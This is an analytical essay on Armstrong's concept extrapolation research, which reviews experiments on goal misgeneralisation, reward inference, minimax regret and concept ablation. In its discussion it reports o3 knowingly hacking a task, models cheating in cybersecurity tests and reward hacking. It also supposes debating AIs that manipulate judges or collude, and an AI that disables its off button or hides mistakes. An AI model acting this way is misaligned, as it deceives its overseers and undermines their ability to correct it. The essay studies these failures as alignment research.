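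Armstrong told AXRP that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method". He defends it by arguing that human values mostly have diminishing returns. Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most answers they might give would lead to a world with both art and people. He thinks combination works poorly when candidate objectives directly oppose each other. An AI with the goals of making paperclips and promoting human flourishing could produce more of both, but no comparable compromise exists between the goals of extreme suffering and happiness.

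### Preserving what never varied in training

A mixture can protect only the things that at least one candidate values. An AI that has learned to distinguish happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with happy humanoid robots. Everyone in its training data was human, so being human made no difference to the reward. Armstrong's proposed protection is a feature-preserving reward, which favours situations that resemble the training environment even in respects that the original reward ignored. A simple version is

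$$R(e) + \alpha \log Q(e)$$

where R is the reward from training, Q(e) is the probability that the AI's original model of the world gives to situation e, and α sets the strength of the preference for familiar situations. Suppose the model gives a world of humans a probability of one in 100 and a world of robots one in a million. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the robots would have to earn about 9.2 more reward than the humans to be worth the change.

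Armstrong thinks a reward like this is almost certainly too restrictive to use unmodified. If the date is one of the features, everything that happens after training is improbable. If everyone in the training data shared some trait, the AI will be biased against people without it. One remedy is to add examples, such as robots labelled as not human, so that the ordinary reward covers the distinction. Another is to exempt certain features, like the date, or to let previously correlated features vary independently. For example, designers could tell a medical AI trained on healthy people that digestion and brain activity may occur without each other, and that brain activity is the one to protect.

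Armstrong warns that each exemption gives the AI another way to go wrong. Each one also requires someone to decide which familiar features matter and which are accidents of the training data. Still, this approach has an advantage over listing every possible failure, because by default it protects features nobody thought about.

### Why behaviour can't settle the question

All these methods need some information about what people want, and it usually comes from something people do, such as labelling a picture or writing a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't supply this information without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The person's policy is

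$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it. If someone always chooses chocolate over fruit, at least three explanations fit that behavior.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses what the reward favours | Prefers chocolate |
| Chooses the opposite of what the reward favours | Prefers fruit |
| Chooses chocolate whatever the reward is | Indifferent |

If the explanations cover the whole policy, they make the same predictions in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

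Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But the bad explanations are hardly more complicated than the policy. In one of them, people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. It requires only the policy, a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

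A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must include where people go wrong and by how much. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore favours the bad ones. Even if it led to the right planner and reward, reversing both would give an almost equally simple pair that fits just as well and has exactly the wrong values.

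Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated, but they can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right answer is short. The result for reversed pairs is firmer because it requires only a language that can express "the opposite of" briefly.

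Inverse reward design has the same ambiguity. If β and every true weight in its formula change sign, the probability of the reward Alice wrote stays the same. A negative β would mean that she tends to write *bad* rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the reversed answer by assuming that β is positive. Aligned AI's researchers likewise assume that a person who picks the image of the coin wants the agent to get the coin.

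Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern what people want or how rationally they pursue it, and they can't be learned from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these will be enough for a system to infer the rest from data. For CoinRun, it may be enough to assume that people usually choose the outcome they want when they can see both outcomes clearly. The assumption helps much less when people can't picture the outcomes or haven't decided what they want.

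## Has concept extrapolation worked in experiments?

In the main test of concept extrapolation so far, Aligned AI tried to build an agent for the game *CoinRun* that goes for the coin instead of running to the end of the level. The agent partly succeeded, doing clearly better than a standard one without receiving any reward in the new levels. However, the experiment covers only one game with two plausible goals, and the algorithm is proprietary.

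### Two candidates and one bit of feedback

The standard agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also trained on levels of this kind, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving images from its first 50 steps. ACE used these images to produce its candidate rewards for the coin and the end of the level, and a person chose the coin reward with one bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen reward.

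The researchers tested the results on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper calls the last result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent" because the ACE agent's lead over the baseline, 16.20 points, is about 4.5 times the standard agent's 3.63. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable, since any agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. But the standard agent's lead is so small that the multiple depends heavily on the exact baseline. A baseline one point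 lower would make the improvement 3.7-fold, and one point higher would make it 5.8-fold. The 12.57-point gap between the two agents doesn't depend on the baseline.

With so many test levels, a gap that large can't be due to luck in which levels were chosen. But the paper gives only one score for each agent, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The agents' behaviour is further evidence that the goal had changed. In one level, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin. The researchers picked this example, but an agent still trying to go right would have no obvious reason to turn back.

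The paper says ACE used no new reward information in the new environment. Strictly, that is true only of the agent with 65.42%, because a person's choice between two candidate rewards is information about the reward. The choice supplied only one bit, which was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take at least ten yes-or-no answers, which is still little information, but no number of answers would identify the right reward if it were not among the candidates.

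The ACE agent also had some practice in the new levels, which the standard agent did not. A better comparison would have also given the standard agent 100,000 steps there, with a reward for reaching the end of the level. The extra practice probably added little to the ACE agent's general skill, since the standard agent needed 200 million steps, but the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect.

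Even the best agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. The paper has no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so we can't tell how many misses came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than running into monsters. The agent may have kept part of its old goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then a different one, with 3 million steps for each. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. If CoinRun agents behave similarly, choosing the right reward and training on it briefly may not remove the wrong goal.

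Brown and Young's agents also had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs that the researchers had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Results like these could help researchers predict which wrong goals to look for, but the method doesn't correct those goals.

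*CoinRun* reports results for only one standard test of goal misgeneralisation, but concludes that ACE should be able to solve many of the others. No independent group appears to have published a replication, and the paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs without enough detail for anyone else to rebuild it. Other researchers can more easily check the general idea with open methods that train several predictors to fit the same labels in different ways. Most of the evidence from these methods comes from images and text.

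### Birds, faces and chest drains

Aligned AI also started with images. Its 2022 HappyFaces benchmark has pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the system is then given pictures whose words and expressions don't match, it has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. Armstrong told AXRP that choosing just these two features reflects a human judgement about which ones matter. But a benchmark only sets a task, and the scores that show whether such a task is feasible come mainly from Lee and colleagues.

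They altered existing datasets so that a misleading feature predicted every training label. In one, every water bird was on a water background and every land bird on a land background. In another, everyone with a slightly open mouth wore lipstick and no one else did. In a third, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" identified the contradictions. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of label and feature it classified least accurately, such as water birds on land.

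| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open or not | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Relation between two sentences | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

These are large gains, but the earlier methods were unlikely to do well on this test. They give more weight to training examples that break the misleading pattern, and here there were none. They also didn't use the unlabelled examples from the new setting. A more informative comparison is with two classifiers that the researchers trained separately and then chose between in the same way. This approach scored only 36.0% on the birds, presumably because both classifiers had learned to rely on the background.

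Lee and colleagues' method was less impressive when the training data already contained some examples that broke the pattern. On the standard version of the face dataset, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method called JTT. But JTT's result depended on tuning with group labels. When JTT was tuned for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, below the 55.0% of Lee and colleagues' method.

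Lee and colleagues also tested their method on the chest-drain example that Franklin and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. This test is a better guide to practical use than the altered datasets, because the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs was not introduced deliberately. They measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, where 0.5 is guessing. For patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, ordinary training scored 0.717 and the new method scored 0.737, an improvement that might be too small to notice in a hospital. To get it, the researchers also balanced the unlabelled images so that equal numbers did and didn't show a drain, which they could do only because somebody had already identified drains as the problem.

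The method did better on a large set of tissue images, where the task was to detect tumours in samples from a hospital not in the labelled data. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. This is evidence that it can work outside artificial puzzles, at least when the new setting is another hospital.

### How much depends on the unlabelled data?

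Armstrong thinks a system can tell from unlabelled data which features have separated. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that it also matters how often the misleading feature gives the right answer in those data. They varied this proportion and compared Lee and colleagues' method with D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to contradict the first on every unlabelled example.

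Each method worked best at a different proportion. Suppose the first classifier has learned to tell cows from camels by the background. If the background is right for half of the new pictures, the predictions of a classifier that looks at the animal will be statistically independent of the first one's, which is what Lee and colleagues' method looks for. If the background is always wrong, the right classifier will disagree with the first one every time, and D-BAT will find it. Away from the best proportion, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

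The loss that Lee and colleagues' method minimises explains why. If there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and three quarters of each appear against their usual background, the mutual information between animal and background is 0.13 instead of zero. The loss then penalises the correct pair of classifiers, and a classifier that mixes the two features may score better. Designers can't check this proportion without labelling some of the new data, and they wanted the system to work out how to label it.

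Benoit and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the choice of network and its earlier training. Replacing the best choice with the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and the best choice for one dataset was not the best for another. In one experiment with D-BAT, they kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled data. With the first set of unlabelled data, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more complex one 56.7%. With the second set, the simple network scored 55.4% and the complex one 77.0%.

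Increasing the number of candidates from two to five didn't meaningfully improve the results, even though the researchers assumed that someone would always pick the best one. Disagreement between candidates isn't enough on its own. Suppose two test pictures both show cows. One classifier answers "camel, camel", another "cow, camel" and a third "camel, cow". No two of them agree on more than half of the pictures, yet none is right about more than half. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n test examples there can be 2n − 1 such classifiers, all different and none better than chance. Diversification works when the network already tends to find features that people care about.

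CoinRun looks like a favourable case because the researchers let ACE explore levels in which they had already separated the coin from the end of the level. The paper doesn't report what happens if the coin is still at the end in most of the new levels, or if the agent rarely sees it.

### Looking for the levels that expose the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, try to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal in the first place. Their method uses regret, which measures how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy in a level θ:

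$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

V is a policy's expected total reward under the true goal. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent is trained to minimise its worst-case regret.

For example, a mouse in a maze might get a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with the cheese in the top left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may leave it with that habit. If the cheese is elsewhere in every level after training, the mouse could get no reward at all. An adversary choosing the training levels would concentrate on the rare ones, where regret can be as high as 1, and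 the mouse would have to learn to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

The experiments used three simple grid games. In two of them, ordinary training on random levels failed unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. The best regret-based method worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on a separate program to calculate the highest possible reward for each level, and real designers would usually lack that help.

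Without that program, the adversary has to estimate the highest possible reward from what the agent has achieved so far. In a game with keys and chests, similar to Langosco and colleagues', the informative levels contained few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret on those levels and neglected them, and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs informative levels. When the original mixture had none, it succeeded only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

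Minimax regret needs a correct reward in the levels where the goals differ, whereas ACE had to work without one. Designers who can build those levels and score them correctly don't need a system to guess what they meant, and minimax regret saves them from finding the levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a written reward may be wrong in such unusual cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there, which would combine the two approaches.

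### Training without the wrong concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns. Developers first find the directions in the model's internal activity that represent the concept. During training, they replace the activity h with

$$h - VV^{\top}h$$

where the columns of V are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. This removes the part of h that lies along them and leaves the rest unchanged. A network learning to distinguish cows from camels could train without access to "grass" and "sand", so it would have to use something else. Unlike ACE, the method doesn't produce alternatives for a person to choose from. The developers have to recognise the unwanted concept themselves.

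Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested concept ablation on language models in nine set-ups, each with training data that showed one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one set-up, the data were French-language recommendations of dangerous things to do in extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally misaligned. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best methods. This evidence against it is weak, because the results varied a lot between set-ups, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers were comparing it with their own new method.

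*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger effect in a closely related experiment. Nadaf identified directions in a 14-billion-parameter model that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Training on narrowly harmful data normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

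But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was training on. Riché and colleagues warn about this kind of result, since preventing all learning also prevents unwanted learning. The random directions show that Nadaf had found something important in the model, but not that a model can learn the intended lesson without the unwanted one, as concept extrapolation would require. The work is also a single-author preprint on one model.

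### What happens when the reward favours the wrong goal?

None of these experiments tests concept extrapolation on a system that is exploiting its reward. CoinRun's training rewards were correct, and so were the labels in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the misleading feature happened to correlate with them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the levels that matter most. The models in the concept-removal experiments were trained on fixed sets of examples, so they had no scorer to exploit.

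HappyFaces is the experiment that most closely resembles specification gaming. Armstrong describes it as a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI that gets its reward from the written labels becomes able to change the text and could write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. But the benchmark itself is an image-classification task. The classifier doesn't write the words and gets no reward for falsifying them, so it has no incentive to misinterpret an ambiguous picture.

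Some evidence comes from models that exploit their rewards, but it concerns a different remedy, inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment resulting from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training environments. The technique limits what else a model learns when it hacks its reward, but it doesn't identify the goal the designers had in mind.

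A direct test could adapt HappyFaces so that an agent writes the captions. The agent would first train on pictures with accurate captions and then discover that writing "happy" on any picture earns the full reward. The method would have to keep "the person is smiling" as a candidate goal after thousands of rewards that contradict it, and the agent would have to stop writing false captions even though they earned rewards. As in the boat race, Lee and colleagues' method would exclude the right goal if it treated those rewards as correct labels.

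## Is concept extrapolation needed if an AI already understands what people mean?

A classifier that learns only from the pictures in HappyFaces has to discover that its labels could refer to the facial expression or to the caption. Users of a current language model that can read images could tell it in English to go by the face and ignore the writing, and it would know what they meant. When researchers designed many of the methods for producing candidate goals, they had in mind systems that couldn't take such an instruction.

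A serious objection to concept extrapolation is that AI systems may already understand what people mean. When o3 told METR that its hack wasn't what the user wanted, it had the right concept and had acted against it. If most specification gaming is like this, AI systems need the motivation to act on what they already know, rather than a better way to work out what people mean.

### What language models changed

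In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how a programmer might get an AI to promote human happiness. Programming languages have no word for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it, then define the terms of that definition, and so on down to mathematical operations and locations in memory. Bostrom thought writing out a complete human goal this way was hopeless. A 2026 post accepts that he was right at the time but argues that people can now convey their intentions to a computer.

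According to the post, a language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, so nobody has to define it. Further training then gets the model to follow instructions. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The post also describes a hypothetical child who asks a model where to find the farm their dog went to. The model inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents, whereas a system that took the question literally might have listed farms.

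GPT-3 presumably had at least as much knowledge of language as the small model that outperformed it. The small model's extra training mostly gave it a tendency to use that knowledge for the person asking. A modest amount of training thus reduced the gap between understanding and motivation.

A commenter on Armstrong's August 2026 post goes further and argues that models learn human values as well as human concepts from human text. On this view, a model's values should extend about as far as people's own, and it should become uncertain where people would also have to stop and think. The commenter isn't entirely reassured, because people evolved under pressure to be *known* as reliable partners, which leaves room for cutting corners when nobody is likely to find out. A model that imitates people would inherit this tendency, and later training could make it worse.

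The 2026 post also calls the problem tractable, not solved. Users can still trick models into ignoring their values. Today's models are also an easy case because they have little long-term memory, so their good behaviour only has to last until the conversation ends.

Even with these concessions, the objection has force. In 2022, Armstrong would have counted it a good success if an AI had just included "make people happy" among its candidate goals. A language model can now list that goal beside "make videos of happy people" and guess which one the designers meant. Developers still have to turn a goal stated in words into something that can score behaviour, and reward models have exploitable errors of their own. But for ordinary intentions, the stage of concept extrapolation that Armstrong expected to be harder has become much easier.

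### Knowing the right course and following it

Armstrong agrees that an AI can know which course people would consider best without taking it. But he concludes from this that an AI's ability to extend values is of little use unless its designers can make it part of the AI's goals. He therefore wants *explicit* value generalisation, in which designers build the mechanism for extending values and connect it to what the AI pursues, rather than hoping that a clever enough model will develop the ability and also act on it.

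His formal version compares two procedures. Let F be the features in the AI's model of the world, h its history of observations and R its goal. When the world turns out to be different from the model, the procedures do the following:

$$\text{empirical generalisation: } (F, h) \mapsto F' \qquad \text{value generalisation: } (F, R, h) \mapsto (F', R')$$

The first task is to find new features that let the AI keep influencing the world effectively. The second also requires finding a new goal R′ that properly extends the old one. Better features alone don't determine R′, so an AI could excel at the first task and still be poor at the second.

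An AI that pursues whatever R′ the second procedure returns can't know the goal without also wanting it. But such an AI has a distinct place for its goal, which a planner reads and acts on. Current language models don't. Training adjusts their parameters until they behave well enough, and nobody can point to the part that holds the goal. A language model could therefore compute R′ perfectly and still act on something else. Armstrong says that researchers already know something about directing reinforcement learners towards uncertain goals, but CoinRun's standard agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. A model trained on a correct R′ could also learn the wrong goal.

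One could reply that bad motivation is itself a failure to generalise, because an AI that behaves well only under supervision has failed to carry its good behaviour into a new situation. This description is useful because researchers can test for the failure directly, but it blurs the distinction between an AI that tries to be safe and fails and one that isn't trying. Better concepts would help the first, while the second may already have every concept it needs, including that of supervision.

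The objection assumes that models reliably know when they are doing wrong, and the evidence for that is mixed. The models in AISI's cybersecurity tests called their own cheating attempts wrong less than half the time. Some of these models may have had a motivational problem, some a conceptual one, and some both.

### The toymaker

Armstrong's other reply is that some questions have no answer for an AI to know. He imagines designers who train an AI chief executive to maximise the value of a company's shares, using examples of good and bad business decisions. They prevent the obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker. The AI then switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes permanently.

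The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only such bears. The bears bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and run their social media accounts brilliantly. The AI had planned this from the start.

Two concepts have splintered. "Raise the share price" has given way to "benefit the shareholders", which is unexpected but not morally puzzling. Someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the money lost. Whether it was right to make the bears at all is a moral question. Armstrong is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he notes that people keep pets less sentient than these bears, and he would want to know whether the bears can suffer. He tried to write a story that would leave most readers wanting to think for longer. Their verdict may then depend on which analogy occurs to them first.

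People don't yet want anything definite here, so the objection from understanding doesn't cover such cases.

The story is less damaging to language models than it may look, though. Much of the AI's failure was ordinary. It never asked the shareholders whether they would exchange their investment for a bear, which any competent human manager would know to do. A current language model could probably point this out and raise Armstrong's worries about tissue and suffering. If the commenter is right that models become uncertain where people would, they would also be appropriately uncertain about the part that remains unsettled.

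However, an AI can't always stop to ask. Armstrong imagines a very capable AI that chooses an innocuous business plan and foresees that one of the people it hires will spend their new salary making the bears. It could hire someone else, but it has to decide whether doing so is worth the extra cost. Any large plan will have side effects like this, so an AI that could predict them all would face unsettled questions whichever plan it chose.

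He also argues that an AI loyal to people's present values might manipulate them in the future. People don't yet have criteria for what would count as trickery in some future situations, so an AI that followed their present criteria would not classify the manipulation as wrong. This argument overlooks that people's present values include views on how to settle new questions, such as a wish not to be rushed. An AI loyal to those views would hesitate. But hesitating for that reason would already be a simple form of value generalisation, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

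### A small, pale, stupid fellow

Armstrong thinks language models are good at discussing a situation once they have the relevant concepts, but poor at noticing when the description they are working from leaves something out. His example comes from the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken, which fit the definition even though anyone in the room could see it was a chicken.

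Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story about Plato. A scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one isn't a real human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude answered that the fellow was clearly human. It recognised the resemblance to the original story and recommended a plucked bird as a better counterexample, but it never considered that the fellow might be one.

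This failure is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt to one model, and Armstrong accepts that he wrote the prompt to mislead. Most people would also take "fellow" to mean a person, and he reports no comparison with human readers. Another commenter pointed out that Plato's audience could see the chicken, while a phrase like "a featherless biped" gives a language model only about 83 bits of information. Armstrong replied that engineers could fix this problem by giving a model a good description of the scene, but that descriptions will fail somewhere else. He thinks each patch will leave new unfamiliar situations that it doesn't cover. He concedes that people who expect steady improvement can cite the same evidence as strong confirmation of their view.

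### The 2026 programme

In a series of posts in 2026, Armstrong set out a plan for building the missing skill. The plan has three components, loosely modelled on research into how human experts make sense of unfamiliar situations.

| Component | What the AI must do | What it would offer on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Notice that it is out of distribution in a way that matters for values | An agent that stops before doing damage |
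| Selection | Work out which features and values bear on the new situation | An agent that asks a person a well-informed question |
| Decision | Reach a good decision, then criticise and improve it, using outside feedback where it helps | An agent that needs to ask less and less often |

The qualification in the first row matters because an AI encounters situations unlike its training data all the time. A delivery robot would be useless if it stopped whenever it saw an unfamiliar hat, but it might be useful if it stopped only when it was about to drive over something like an unfamiliar animal.

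The planned outputs are rigorous solutions to each component, demonstrations on toy problems and new public benchmarks. Armstrong then wants to combine the solutions in a "prealigned" AI, whose moral concepts improve as its knowledge does. Its moral concept of a human being, for instance, would stay connected to whatever it later learned about humans. A fraudster might get such an AI to polish emails by calling it copy-editing. As the AI learned more, it would realise that the emails were defrauding real people and refuse to help, so the fraudster would have to keep it ignorant. But realising that an email is fraudulent doesn't by itself make an AI refuse to write it, so the design depends on a connection between knowledge and goals that the programme has yet to build.

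Most of this was still a proposal when Armstrong wrote. He had his earlier theory and Aligned AI's work, including CoinRun and an image test in which ACE separated "tank" from "dark picture" even though the photographs of tanks all had cloudy skies. He called his initial results promising and said it seemed feasible to add early versions of the three components to several kinds of AI. But he was still looking for colleagues, critics and money, and he leaned towards a company over a research organisation but had not decided. When a commenter asked what the research would involve, he declined to share all the details, saying only that it would not mean training models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems.

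Armstrong acknowledges that the main danger of the research is that it would make AI more capable. To extend a goal properly, an AI has to learn how the things it values relate to everything else. Extending "smiling" to "true happiness" requires knowing about hormones, brains and what people report about their feelings. A method that could do this for a human value could do it for any goal. He also thinks progress on capabilities won't do much for value generalisation in return. He concludes that it's better to do the work early, while models are weaker and easier to control. A commenter who shared much of his outlook doubted that the research would improve capabilities very much.

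The same danger is his main argument for a company, which could keep the method private and choose who used it. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. Armstrong doubts this would be enough, because a board has little power if the staff can leave together for a partner organisation, as he thinks OpenAI's experience showed. He therefore suggests letting the board withdraw the dangerous research and switch the company to selling the safer ideas it had discarded, so that investors wouldn't lose everything.

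Secrecy would also make the evidence harder to check. Outsiders can't rebuild ACE, which is one reason the CoinRun result remains hard to assess. A programme presented as necessary for alignment needs more scrutiny than that, and Armstrong's plan would allow less just when the method began to work.

### Can alignment be split into simpler problems?

Armstrong spent years looking for partial methods that would make an AI safe without teaching it human values in general. He thinks they work, but only within narrow limits. An AI sealed in a box can safely answer only very narrow questions. An AI that is indifferent to being switched off won't resist shutdown, but it has no reason to keep shutdown possible. It might melt down the off button to make a commemorative coin, or build other agents that have no off button. He concludes from cases like these that nobody can divide alignment into simpler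 problems without solving at least some of value generalisation.

Corrigibility is a good test of this claim. A corrigible AI accepts correction. Armstrong wants a stronger form, in which the AI also respects the *purpose* of correction: it keeps the button working, controls any agents it creates, and helps people make an informed decision about whether to press the button. No list of rules could cover every way to frustrate that purpose, so the AI would have to generalise. The coin example supports Armstrong on this point.

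But the AI would only have to generalise the concept of correction, which is much narrower than human values as a whole. It wouldn't need a view about teddy bears as long as it left the decision to people who could still change their minds. Armstrong answers that the AI would still need the other values, because it must weigh correction against everything else that matters. For example, it shouldn't ruin the planet to protect the button. That is true, but avoiding a ruined planet is one of the clearer human preferences. A corrigible AI might manage with a few well-understood values if it deferred to people on most other questions.

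Scalable oversight takes a different approach, helping people judge systems more capable than themselves. Weaker AIs might check a stronger one, or two AIs might debate while a person decides who won. If the debate is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, each AI has a reason to manipulate the judge or secretly sabotage its opponent. If it isn't, they may collude. Armstrong broke several early versions of the idea, mostly by attacking the zero-sum assumption. Others repaired them easily, but he lost confidence in the approach because failing to find a flaw in a heavily patched system does not show that it is safe.

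This warning is sound, and it applies equally to any AI that generalises values. It also does not show that the AI must do the generalising. In scalable oversight, people judge unfamiliar cases and the system helps them apply their judgement. Armstrong recognises this approach and calls it guided generalisation. He doubts that enough human corrections will teach an AI to extend values correctly, or that they will do so before it learns to hide its mistakes.

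Armstrong's argument for necessity also has a weakness. He allows that some method might align an AI with only partial generalisation, but he reasons that, because solving alignment means solving value generalisation, such a method would also solve the full problem. By that definition, if debate or corrigibility succeeded, it would count as a solution to value generalisation, so no successful method could be evidence against his claim. The claim may still be true, but in this form it gives a funder no reason to prefer his programme to work on debate.

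### Would it nearly be enough?

Armstrong argues that value generalisation would almost suffice, using an example from *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo understood the instruction to throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom, and nobody had to tell him not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. An AI with the same skill could work from a short list of principles and fill in the rest at least as well as people do.

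The example may show more than Armstrong intended. Frodo carries the ring to the fire, understands that he is supposed to destroy it, and then claims it for himself. He still knows how the instruction applies, but he is no longer motivated to follow it. Value generalisation is therefore nearly sufficient only if "having" it includes acting on it, and the argument from understanding was about whether systems act on what they understand.

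In 2022, Nate Soares described the same difficulty on a larger scale. He used the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalise far more widely than its alignment. A method from Armstrong's programme might carry values safely through many small changes and then fail at this critical one.

Armstrong told AXRP that he expects things to go "hideously wrong" if an AI's goals keep their original definitions as its model of the world changes, but that designers have solved part of the problem if the goals change too. Soares could accept this account of what a solution would have to do and still doubt that anyone will find one in time.

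Elsewhere Armstrong is more optimistic, because partial methods for carrying values from one situation to the next might support each other. That could make the task more forgiving than the common picture of alignment as a dam, which has to be nearly perfect because a powerful AI will exploit any crack. Combining two leaky dams doesn't help much. But suppose one principle says that a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as for one, and another says that a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither principle alone can compare the happiness of two humans with 19 times that happiness for a dog. Combined, they value the humans' happiness at 20 times the dog's, so it is worth more.

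This shows that partial principles can add up, but not that they will add up faster than an AI finds ways around them. Armstrong notes that a separate detector for changes of environment would become something for the AI to hack. He would therefore make the method part of how the AI learns, which requires designers who can control that learning.

Others doubt Soares's premise. One argument is that capabilities require a lot of knowledge, whereas alignment only requires pointing the system at knowledge it already has. OpenAI spent millions of dollars training GPT-3, for instance, but only thousands fine-tuning it to summarise. This shows that steering can be cheap, but summarising was hardly a new kind of situation for a model trained on so much text. Another argument is that people can use better capabilities for oversight. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a later review of the debate, argues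 that the turn has not happened yet and that observing today's language models can't settle what would happen if it did. If so, these models' good grasp of human intentions is evidence about the present problem, but not much evidence about the one Soares describes.

### How would anyone check?

A commenter told Armstrong they couldn't see how to verify that a prealigned AI's actions met its moral goals. He answered that the assurance would come from the design. With a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. The theory could include known failures, such as wireheading, that a proper extension must avoid.

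A proof would need a formal standard for extending a value well, so Armstrong's own proof would face a problem he raises in the same series. He argues that people can't formally define their values across all possible futures, and that the rigour of formal alignment plans is an illusion because it holds only while their assumptions do.

He also borrows an idea from numerical integration, where mathematicians follow a changing quantity in small steps. A good method has to control the global error, meaning the total after many steps, as well as the local error added at each one. If each step adds a local error ε and enlarges the existing error by a fraction g, the total grows as

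$$e_{n+1} = (1 + g)\,e_n + \varepsilon$$

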